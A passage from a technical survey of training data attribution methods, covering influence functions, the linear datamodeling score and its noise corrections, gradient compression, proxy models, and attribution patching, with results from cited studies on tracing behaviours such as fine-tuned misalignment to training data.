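$$-\frac{\alpha m}{1-\alpha}$$

but the influence scores predict $-\alpha m$. They use the curvature of the loss over the full dataset, although removing the group also removes some of that curvature. The true effect is 1.0025 times the prediction when the group is 0.25% of the data, and 1.33 times the prediction when it is 25%. A multiplier fitted on the small groups would leave the predictions for the largest groups about a quarter too small.

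The one-step Newton approximation recomputes the curvature without the group and takes one step towards the new minimum. It corrects this error exactly in the example, and it came close to the retraining results on most of the datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every group, which removes much of the saving in compute.

Koh and colleagues proved that influence scores underestimate the effect of removing examples in some restricted cases, such as removing several copies of one example. They also constructed cases where this pattern does not hold, and in their experiments it failed for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the high rank correlations will hold beyond the datasets they studied, and all the models they tested were convex, with a single minimum.

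Influence scores can still be useful when their order is correct but their sizes are wrong. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset of statements about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labelled. They found that a rule's influence correlated with how many examples it labelled, but not with its average accuracy. They concluded that people who write such rules should concentrate on coverage.

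### The linear datamodeling score

Groups that a researcher selects may favour one scoring method over another, so the standard test, LDS, uses random subsets. To compute it, a researcher:

1. draws $M$ random subsets of the training data, usually containing half of the examples each;
2. trains several models on each subset, with different random seeds;
3. averages the models' outputs on each test query;
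4. predicts the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it; and
5. computes the Spearman correlation between predictions and averages across the subsets, separately for each query, and then averages over the $Q$ queries.

As a formula,

$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \text{Spearman}_{m=1,\dots,M}\left(\sum_{z \in S_m} s_q(z),\ \bar f_q(S_m)\right)$$

where $s_q(z)$ is the estimated effect of including example $z$ on query $q$, and $\bar f_q(S_m)$ is the average output of the models trained on subset $S_m$.

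The test covers the whole training set, and the same retrained models can be reused for any number of queries and scoring methods. But it checks only whether the predictions are in the right order, not whether their sizes are right. The effects of removing random subsets are also relatively easy to predict. Koh and colleagues note that when the training set is large, removing a random subset should change the model's parameters little, whereas removing a coherent group of the same size may change them much more. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing one data source or topic.

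LDS can also be high when the predictions for individual examples are wrong. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model learns it if its training data contains at least one of them. If each document is in a random half of the subsets, the best additive prediction gives each a contribution of 0.5 and correlates at 0.82 with the actual outcomes. According to these contributions, deleting one document from the full dataset would remove half of the effect, but it actually removes none.

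In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such interactions matter. They fitted an additive model, which gives each group of training data a fixed contribution, directly to retraining outcomes. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, the additive model explained 57.9% of the variance on held-out subsets, while a model that allowed for interactions explained 66.8%. On a reasoning task they designed to have strong interactions, allowing for them reduced the prediction error by 89%. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for some data, but they will do badly where the model's output depends on several pieces of information together.

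### Noise in the retrained models

The reference quantity in LDS is the average output over all possible training runs, but a researcher can only estimate it from a few. Vary and colleagues worked out how much this lowers the observed correlation. Noise that is independent of the scores leaves the covariance unchanged but adds to the variance of the outputs, and averaging over $R$ seeds divides the added variance by $R$. This gives

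$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from changing the subset. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to Spearman correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. In 220 settings, this conversion was off by less than 0.006 on average.

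On CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 3.43, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.385 with five seeds. The table shows the formula's results for all three setups.

| Setup | Noise ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.462 |
| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.498 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.495 |

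A method that is equally accurate on images and text would thus seem clearly worse on images. Within one setup, the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not change the methods' expected ranking.

Averaging over more seeds reduces the error, but Vary and colleagues found a correction that needs fewer training runs. They train at least two models on each subset and use the differences between them to estimate the noise variance. If the variance from changing the subset is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43, the averaged outputs of two seeds have a variance of $1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715$. Subtracting half of the estimated noise variance leaves the subset variance of 1, and using that value to compute the correlation removes the shrinkage. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left much less bias than averaging over 20 seeds without it.

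Using few subsets causes a separate bias. If the true Spearman correlation is 0.48 and the data are normally distributed, four subsets give about 0.39 on average. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a second rank statistic, Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the subsets in pairs:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and as few as four came within about 3.2% of the score from 300 subsets. But each output in that test was averaged over 40 training runs, so even four subsets required 160 runs. The results were also averaged over 2,000 queries. A researcher explaining one behaviour has far fewer queries to average over and will need more subsets.

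The influence scores also vary, depending on which trained copy of the model a researcher uses to compute them. Averaging over copies usually raises LDS. Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of a large ensemble to within 0.008, in most cases from only two copies.

They also reproduced the usual five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy. A test that would otherwise need 500 training runs would need roughly 100 to 240. The corrections make LDS a more accurate measure of the agreement between scores and average outputs, but they cannot improve the scores. On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464. Correcting for training noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the remaining disagreement has other causes.

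### The dispute over fragility

In 2020, Basu and colleagues argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. They began with a network for the Iris data that was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

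Larger networks mostly had lower correlations. On MNIST, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for ResNet-50. It also varied by test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network. The benefit of weight decay was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

Epifano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the difference from earlier results to the earlier work's lack of statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence from it alone. For an ordinary classifier, this is close to logistic regression, so their design may have hidden an effect of depth.

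They also questioned whether Spearman correlation is a good measure of success. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the predicted changes closely followed the actual ones, apart from their scale, in only one. In the other, they differed considerably. When they continued training on MNIST, the test loss jumped around instead of settling, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where they had computed the scores.

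Their own results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still showed poor correlations for the larger networks. They concluded that a flawed test is not evidence for or against the scores. The noise formula supports their doubts about single deletions. Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.43 when they varied half of the training set, and deleting one image has a far smaller effect, which would make the ratio larger. If the ratio were 100, even a perfect score tested with one run per deletion would show a correlation of only 0.10.

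*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later reported negative results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples into a larger set of benign ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. When 8% of the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time on Llama2, no better than random choice. Ranking examples by the similarity of the model's internal states succeeded 97.7% of the time. On a task with five categories of emotion, the gradient-based methods succeeded 27% to 33% of the time and similarity 88.5%.

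These are large differences, but Li and colleagues mostly assumed which examples were influential. They counted an example as correct if it belonged to the same class as the test input, and internal states are naturally similar for inputs of the same kind. They checked part of this by retraining, and models fine-tuned on the examples selected by similarity performed better on two of three datasets. This shows that the selected examples made good training data, but not that similarity predicts the effect of removing them.

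Li and colleagues proposed three causes for the failure. The first is that damping can dominate the Hessian of a LoRA model, so using the inverse Hessian adds almost nothing to a plain comparison of gradients. This fits their results, since the methods with and without a Hessian often performed alike. The second is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged.

The third argument is that the size of a parameter change does not predict how behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This is a weaker argument against influence scores because they also depend on the direction of the movement, so even a large change adds nothing to an output's score if it doesn't affect that output.

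*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) handles the noise differently, by treating each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The change can be in the average output, its variance, or the whole shape of the distribution. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. LDS would largely miss this increase in variability because it uses average outputs.

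They also gave a new justification for the influence formula. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters at training step $t$ to giving example $z$ less weight. With step size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, it changes at each step according to

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\, b_t \nabla L(z)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and $b_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. On average, the sensitivity stops changing when $Hr$ equals $\nabla L(z)$ up to a constant factor, which gives the usual inverse-Hessian formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for long training runs, under assumptions that do not require the loss to be convex.

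This weakens the objection that influence functions have no basis in deep learning because neural networks have many minima. It doesn't guarantee accuracy for models whose training stops early, or for the removal of large groups, where linear extrapolation can still fail. It also suggests why scores can match a single retrained model poorly even when they predict the average over many runs reasonably well. The evidence on fragility is therefore mixed. Single deletions in large datasets are too noisy to settle the question, while tests on random subsets show real but moderate accuracy.

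### Removing all data with a known property

None of these tests checks whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn a behaviour. *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, uses a more controlled design. The researchers split a training corpus into sentences that have a chosen property and sentences that don't, then train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model shows the behaviour, the removed sentences were needed for it, and good influence scores should rank them highly.

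They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ only in the phenomenon being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these pairs, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

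They tested world knowledge similarly, by removing sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two parts. Besides the main corpus, Common Corpus, they used a model trained on Wikipedia.

The table shows top-10 precision, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property, for the best of three influence methods on the largest models. The last column compares this with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query.

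| Property | Example | Top-10 precision | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
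| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best method for all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was the best for facts. Comparing gradients without curvature was consistently the worst method.

The keyword search did perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so it found sentences containing the right one. The same approach failed on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so a sentence that mentions France alone scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. The search did much better on facts when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct statement. A simple search can therefore beat an influence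 method when the property depends on a single word, so any validation should include such a search for comparison.

Retrieved sentences without the property lower precision, but they may still be relevant. A model could learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a male noun to a male pronoun. Many of the sentences without the property had a partial cue of this kind, such as a negation without the word that depends on it.

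For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten K-FAC results mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences about Paris alone can make Paris a more likely answer when the model has to choose between cities. The researchers may have removed some of the results with one name, since their filter took out sentences with only one of the names if that name was less common, but their precision measure counted only sentences with both names.

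Other results look more like mistakes by the method. About 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when the text is very short.

The filtering also worked better for grammar than for facts. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words that need a negation from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia met the condition that the full model knew them and the filtered model did not. The filtered models evidently learned many facts from sentences that the filter missed, or guessed them from related information, so the list of sentences responsible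 is incomplete.

The researchers used one architecture and trained each model with only one seed, so some pairs may have passed the filter by chance. In one case, the smallest model's accuracy on reflexives rose by 3.6 points after they removed the reflexive sentences. They also judged the partial cues by inspecting and classifying the text, not by retraining. Retraining without the sentences that contain partial cues, using several seeds, would show whether the model learned from them.

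## Comparing gradients after compression or on a smaller model

The simplest influence score leaves out the Hessian and compares two gradients. For a training example with gradient $g$ and a query with gradient $g'$, the score is their inner product $g^{\top} g'$ or their cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. The reference quantity is this score computed from the full gradients of the model under study. Researchers rarely compute it for a large training set because the gradients take too much storage.

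Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the 365 million passages on which they had trained a language model with eight billion parameters. Storing a full gradient for every passage, at two bytes per entry, would take 5.8 million terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which reduces the total to about 48 terabytes at the same precision.

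### How much noise random projection adds

Random projection multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows. Its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Each of the $k$ resulting numbers is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. For two gradients of length 1 with cosine $c$, the inner product of the projections is correct on average, and its standard deviation is

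$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c^2}{k}}$$

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, so 4,096 dimensions are as accurate for a model with ten billion parameters as for one with ten million. At $k = 4{,}096$, the noise on a cosine near zero is $1/64$, or about 0.016.

This error is small on average but large enough to make a search return the wrong examples. Suppose a million training examples are unrelated to the query and to each other, so their true cosines are all zero. The average error is 0.012, but the largest of a million such errors is typically almost five standard deviations, or about 0.076. Suppose ten more examples did teach the model the behaviour, each with a true cosine of 0.05. About 690 of the unrelated examples score above 0.05 by chance, and only one or two of the ten relevant examples can be expected to reach the top ten. With 65,536 dimensions, the standard deviation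 of the error falls to 0.004 and the largest chance score to about 0.02, so the ten relevant examples rank first.

Researchers often justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It guarantees that, for $n$ vectors, a number of dimensions proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all pairwise distances to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) states the same guarantee for inner products, but with an error proportional to the lengths of the two vectors. When the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as most pairs of gradients are, this error can be many times larger than the inner product.

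The lemma also doesn't cover scores that use an inverse curvature matrix, because projection changes the matrix that the researcher inverts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, prove that without damping, $k$ must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, this is usually close to the number of training examples. With damping $\lambda$, the required $k$ grows instead with the effective dimension

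$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the curvatures along the principal directions. For curvatures of 100 and 1 and a damping of 10, this is $100/110 + 1/11 = 1$, although the rank is 2. A projection size that works at one damping value may therefore be too small at a lower one. Hu and colleagues also point to experiments in which more dimensions did not always give better scores, because the best damping value changed with the projection size.

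The number of candidates matters too. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier method based on random projection, on finding sentences that state a given fact. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result) was 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates, as in earlier work, but 0.001 when the method had to search 19.6 million sentences. The smaller test did not reveal this failure, which Chang and colleagues attribute mostly to the output that TRAK differentiates and to its lack of normalisation, so projection noise may have played little part.

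### Using fewer parameters or checkpoints

Another way to shrink a gradient is to compute it for only some of the parameters. In the notation used for K-FAC, the inner product of two gradients for one layer and a single prediction is $(a^{\top}a')(s^{\top}s')$. In the last layer of a language model, the output gradient $s$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token. Two sentences that state the same fact in English and in Japanese have different correct tokens, so their last-layer similarity can be close to zero even if training on them changes the earlier layers in the same way.

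The gradient for even one layer can be large. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared gradients for 400 examples of insecure code and 400 from an aligned dataset, using only the final attention projection layer. Each gradient had more than 26 million entries. Storing them is manageable for 800 examples, but a million examples would take over 50 terabytes.

LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that together form an adapter. If the gradient for $W$ is $G$, the gradients for $B$ and $A$ are $GA^{\top}$ and $B^{\top}G$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and an adapter of rank 32, the adapter gradients have 262,144 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $G$. If fine-tuning changed only the adapters, nothing is lost, because these gradients cover every parameter that changed. If training changed all the weights, the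 adapter gradients contain only the projections of $G$ given by $A$ and $B$. LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the adapter gradient is initially a random projection of $G$.

Researchers can also save computation by using fewer checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is based on what happens in a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on an example moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, which lowers the loss on the query by about $\eta\, g^{\top} g'$. Adding this up over all the steps that used the example would give its total contribution. TracIn approximates the sum with $T$ checkpoints:

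$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla L(z', \theta_t)$$

Each checkpoint requires another gradient for every training example, so Paulo and colleagues used only the last checkpoint. This can miss an example that taught the model something early on, because the example's gradient shrinks once the model predicts it well.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that the earlier stages of training matter in *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for data attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to compute LDS. EK-FAC, which uses only the final model, scored 0.257. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and approximates the curvature in each, scored 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, scored 0.983. SOURCE and MAGIC do more than average gradient products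 over checkpoints, so this isn't a direct test of how many checkpoints TracIn needs.

### Dividing by the length of the gradient

The inner product is the right measure by TracIn's reasoning, because an example with a longer gradient moves the model further. In practice, however, a few examples with very long gradients rank near the top for almost every query. Unit normalisation divides each gradient by its length, which turns the inner product into a cosine. This changes the score from a measure of how much an example affects the query to a measure of that effect relative to the example's effect on the model overall.

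Normalisation can favour very short texts. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and one token in the text matches the query exactly. If the text's gradient is the sum over its tokens, as in Chang and colleagues' method, its inner product with the query is 1 at any text length. But the cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.05 for 400. This may explain why verbless fragments ranked highly in *Under the Influence*.

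Many fine-tuning methods average over tokens instead. The inner product is then $1/n$, so the four-token text scores 100 times as high as the longer one, and normalisation reduces this advantage to a factor of ten. A researcher therefore needs to know whether the gradients are sums or averages to tell whether normalisation causes the bias towards short texts or reduces it.

### LESS and TrackStar

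LESS (Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these shortcuts to select fine-tuning data for a target task. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes LESS as applying random projection to LoRA gradients and storing the results for similarity searches. LESS scores each training example by summing its cosine similarities to the target examples over several checkpoints, weighted by learning rate, and keeps the top 5%. Xia and colleagues evaluated LESS by fine-tuning models on the selected data and testing them on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), BBH (reasoning) and TyDiQA (questions in many languages). They argued that the method finds data that exemplifies the required reasoning skills, not just data that looks similar.

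Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text. After they corrected for noise within each dataset, the gradients of different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine of about 0.4, while those of the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine of about zero. The pattern held from early pretraining to the end of post-training, and for models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters.

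The data LESS selected showed the same preference. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU as in the pool it came from, and step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH.

Kim and colleagues also compressed their gradients, but they averaged over thousands of pairs, so projection noise cannot explain the result. Full gradients would show the same preference. Better compression would not help, because the gap is between the reference quantity and the target effect. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often does raise benchmark scores, but the gap is more of a problem for a researcher looking for the source of a harmful behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a search for data with gradients like those of harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and maths questions.

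TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, adds corrections for features that many texts share. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser recorded during training;
2. project the result to 65,536 dimensions;
3. multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is an estimate of curvature made from the projected gradients; and
4. divide by the length.

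The score is the inner product of two processed gradients. $R$ is a weighted mixture of two matrices, one estimated from training gradients and the other from the queries' gradients, which reduces the effect of wording that all the queries share. The weight on the query matrix is a fitted constant, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.90 for short Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the longer passages of the training corpus.

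They tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts in two ways. They checked whether it retrieved sentences that state the fact. They also ran what they call a tail-patch test, in which they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, averaged over the top ten sentences. TrackStar did better than other gradient-based methods on both tests. The keyword search BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences raised the probability more.

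The tail-patch test measures an actual change in the model and is feasible at a scale where retraining isn't. But it measures the effect of seeing a sentence once more at the end of training, rather than the effect of never having seen it. It also covers only retrieved sentences, so it can't reveal influential ones that the method missed. In Quirke and colleagues' retraining test, TrackStar had an LDS of 0.184, against 0.257 for EK-FAC on uncompressed gradients. They regard this gap as consistent with compression lowering the score, but the two methods also differ in normalisation and in how they estimate curvature, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

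### Using gradients from a smaller model

Gradients also take less computation on a smaller model. *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility* (2026) gives a condition under which using the smaller model preserves the ranking of examples. If the large model's gradients are roughly a rotated and rescaled version of the small model's, two examples keep their order as long as the gap between their scores exceeds the error in that approximation. This result follows from the assumption that the gradients are related in this way, which needs testing for each pair of models.

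Test results are mixed. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on the same data as the target. Substitutes from the target's architecture family approximated its scores well even when their sizes differed, but substitutes from another family failed, even when trained to imitate the target's outputs. Paulo and colleagues compared scores across ordinary language models fine-tuned on the same harmful advice. On car advice, the scores of most pairs of models had Spearman correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness explains only part of the disagreement. Filtering one model's data using another's scores generally affected misalignment less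 than using the model's own scores.

These findings are compatible. Paulo and colleagues' models are all transformers, which count as one family in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but their pretraining data differed. Sharing an architecture is evidently not enough when models have already learned different things.

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building the small model out of the large one. Its method, IProX, first replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thin matrices. The usual factorization keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals. IProX instead gives more importance to errors where the layer's inputs are typically large or the loss is sensitive, using the same two averages as K-FAC. It then trains the small model briefly to match the large model's gradients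 and outputs.

Chen and colleagues used each small model to select 5% of a fine-tuning dataset, then fine-tuned the large model on the selection. The table shows the large model's average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with the size of the small model in brackets. The IProX column shows results for the smallest version they tested.

| Large model | Selected by the large model itself | Selected by an ordinary small model | Selected by IProX |
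|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

IProX did better every time, but in three of the four cases its model was also larger. The fairest comparison is Qwen3-4B, where the gain was 0.37 points. For Llama3.2-3B, building the IProX model and computing the scores took 43 to 51 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for the ordinary small model and 90 for the large one.

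Benchmark scores are also an indirect test of whether IProX preserves influence. For Gemma3-4B, data selected by IProX gave a better result than data selected by the large model. A perfect copy of the large model's ranking would have given the same score as the large model, so a higher score is not evidence of a closer match. Chen and colleagues compared rankings directly for a four-layer network on an artificial task, where their compression preserved influence much better than the usual compression. The same comparison on the language models would be more informative than the benchmark scores.

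### Whether curvature can be left out

All these methods save more if a researcher can also leave out the curvature matrix. On one machine with eight GPUs, Quirke and colleagues' library could run plain gradient comparison on a model with 72 billion parameters, but it could run EK-FAC only on a model with 14 billion.

In fine-tuning, leaving out curvature seems to do little harm. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the cosine of projected LoRA gradients by removing the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring fifth of the data and retraining. On all three of their advice datasets, the two methods changed the misalignment rate by similar amounts, with EK-FAC slightly ahead. *Under the Influence* cites an earlier study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as finding that the two often match. The two studies are not independent evidence, because they share several authors and study the same behaviour.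 Quirke and colleagues' LDS results, which are sometimes compared with these, don't bear on the question because they included no method without curvature.

In pretraining, on the other hand, plain gradient comparison was consistently the worst method in *Under the Influence*. Several differences between the setups could explain this:

- **The data.** Paulo and colleagues' training examples were all harmful advice in the same style. In a pretraining corpus, texts differ in format and subject, and a curvature matrix reduces the weight of directions that many texts share. With uniform data, it has less to correct.
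- **The parameters.** Paulo and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, where Li and colleagues' argument about damping would make the two methods nearly equivalent.
- **The query.** Paulo and colleagues combined the gradients of 440 answers, weighted by how misaligned each answer was, which cancels much of what the answers have in common. The pretraining study used one pair of sentences at a time.
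- **The test.** Removing a fifth of the data tolerates many errors in the ranking, while precision in the top ten does not.

The last difference alone could explain much of the disagreement, because a noisy score can pick out a useful fifth of the data and still get the top ten wrong. Running both tests on one model would show how much it explains.

Two methods can also match because neither works. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no attribution method, including EK-FAC, beat random removal on most of the behaviours tested. In one case, removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

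Paulo and colleagues' methods did beat random removal, so this doesn't explain their result. They found that the cosine largely agreed with EK-FAC on one model, OLMo 3 7B, and then used only the cosine for ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. They didn't repeat the comparison with EK-FAC on those ten, but they did retrain each one on filtered data. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data always left the model less misaligned than removing the lowest-scoring fifth. This supports using the cosine to filter data on those models, though EK-FAC might have done better on some of them.

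## Estimating the effect of changing an activation from gradients

Researchers also use gradients to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, differentiating with respect to activations instead of parameters. They can check an estimate by changing the activation in the trained model and measuring the effect, which takes one extra run and no retraining.

### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

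Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. A standard task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names. To measure the effect of one component, such as an attention head, a researcher:

1. runs the model on the first prompt and records a score $M$ for its output, such as the log-probability of "Mary";
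2. runs it on the contrasting prompt and saves the component's activation $a'$;
3. runs the first prompt again, replacing the component's activation $a$ with $a'$ and letting the later layers respond; and
4. subtracts the original score from the new one.

The first two runs cover every component, but the third step takes a separate forward pass for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head on 50 pairs of prompts takes 7,200 forward passes.

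Attribution patching replaces those runs with a first-order Taylor estimate. Writing $\delta = a' - a$ for the change in the activation,

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)^{\top}\delta$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. The same 50 pairs therefore take 100 forward passes and 50 backward passes, whether the researcher wants scores for 144 heads or for every neuron.

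The choice of $M$ matters more here than in exact patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method fails if $M$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any change, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and so is every estimate.

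The way a researcher combines results across prompts can also make the proxy differ from its reference quantity. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the size of its average effect, but they average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. A component that raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an exact importance of 0 but an estimated importance of 1, even if every gradient estimate is perfect.

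### A saturated example

Suppose the activation is a single number $x$ and the score is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Patching moves $x$ from 4 to −4. The score falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.964. But the slope at $x = 4$ is only 0.01766, so attribution patching predicts a change of $0.01766 \times (-8) = -0.141$, about a seventh of the true effect.

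Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation, not the parameters. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. In the example, the second derivative is −0.01703, so the new term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 64 \times (-0.01703) = -0.545$ and the corrected estimate is −0.686.

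They also use this term to decide which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} = \frac{0.545}{0.141} \approx 3.9$$

When $R$ is far below 1, curvature hardly changes the estimate. At 3.9, the omitted term is almost four times as large as the estimate, so the estimate is useless even as a rough guide to the size of the effect. When $R$ is this high, higher-order terms probably matter too, so the corrected estimate may also be inaccurate, as in the example, where it is still 29% short.

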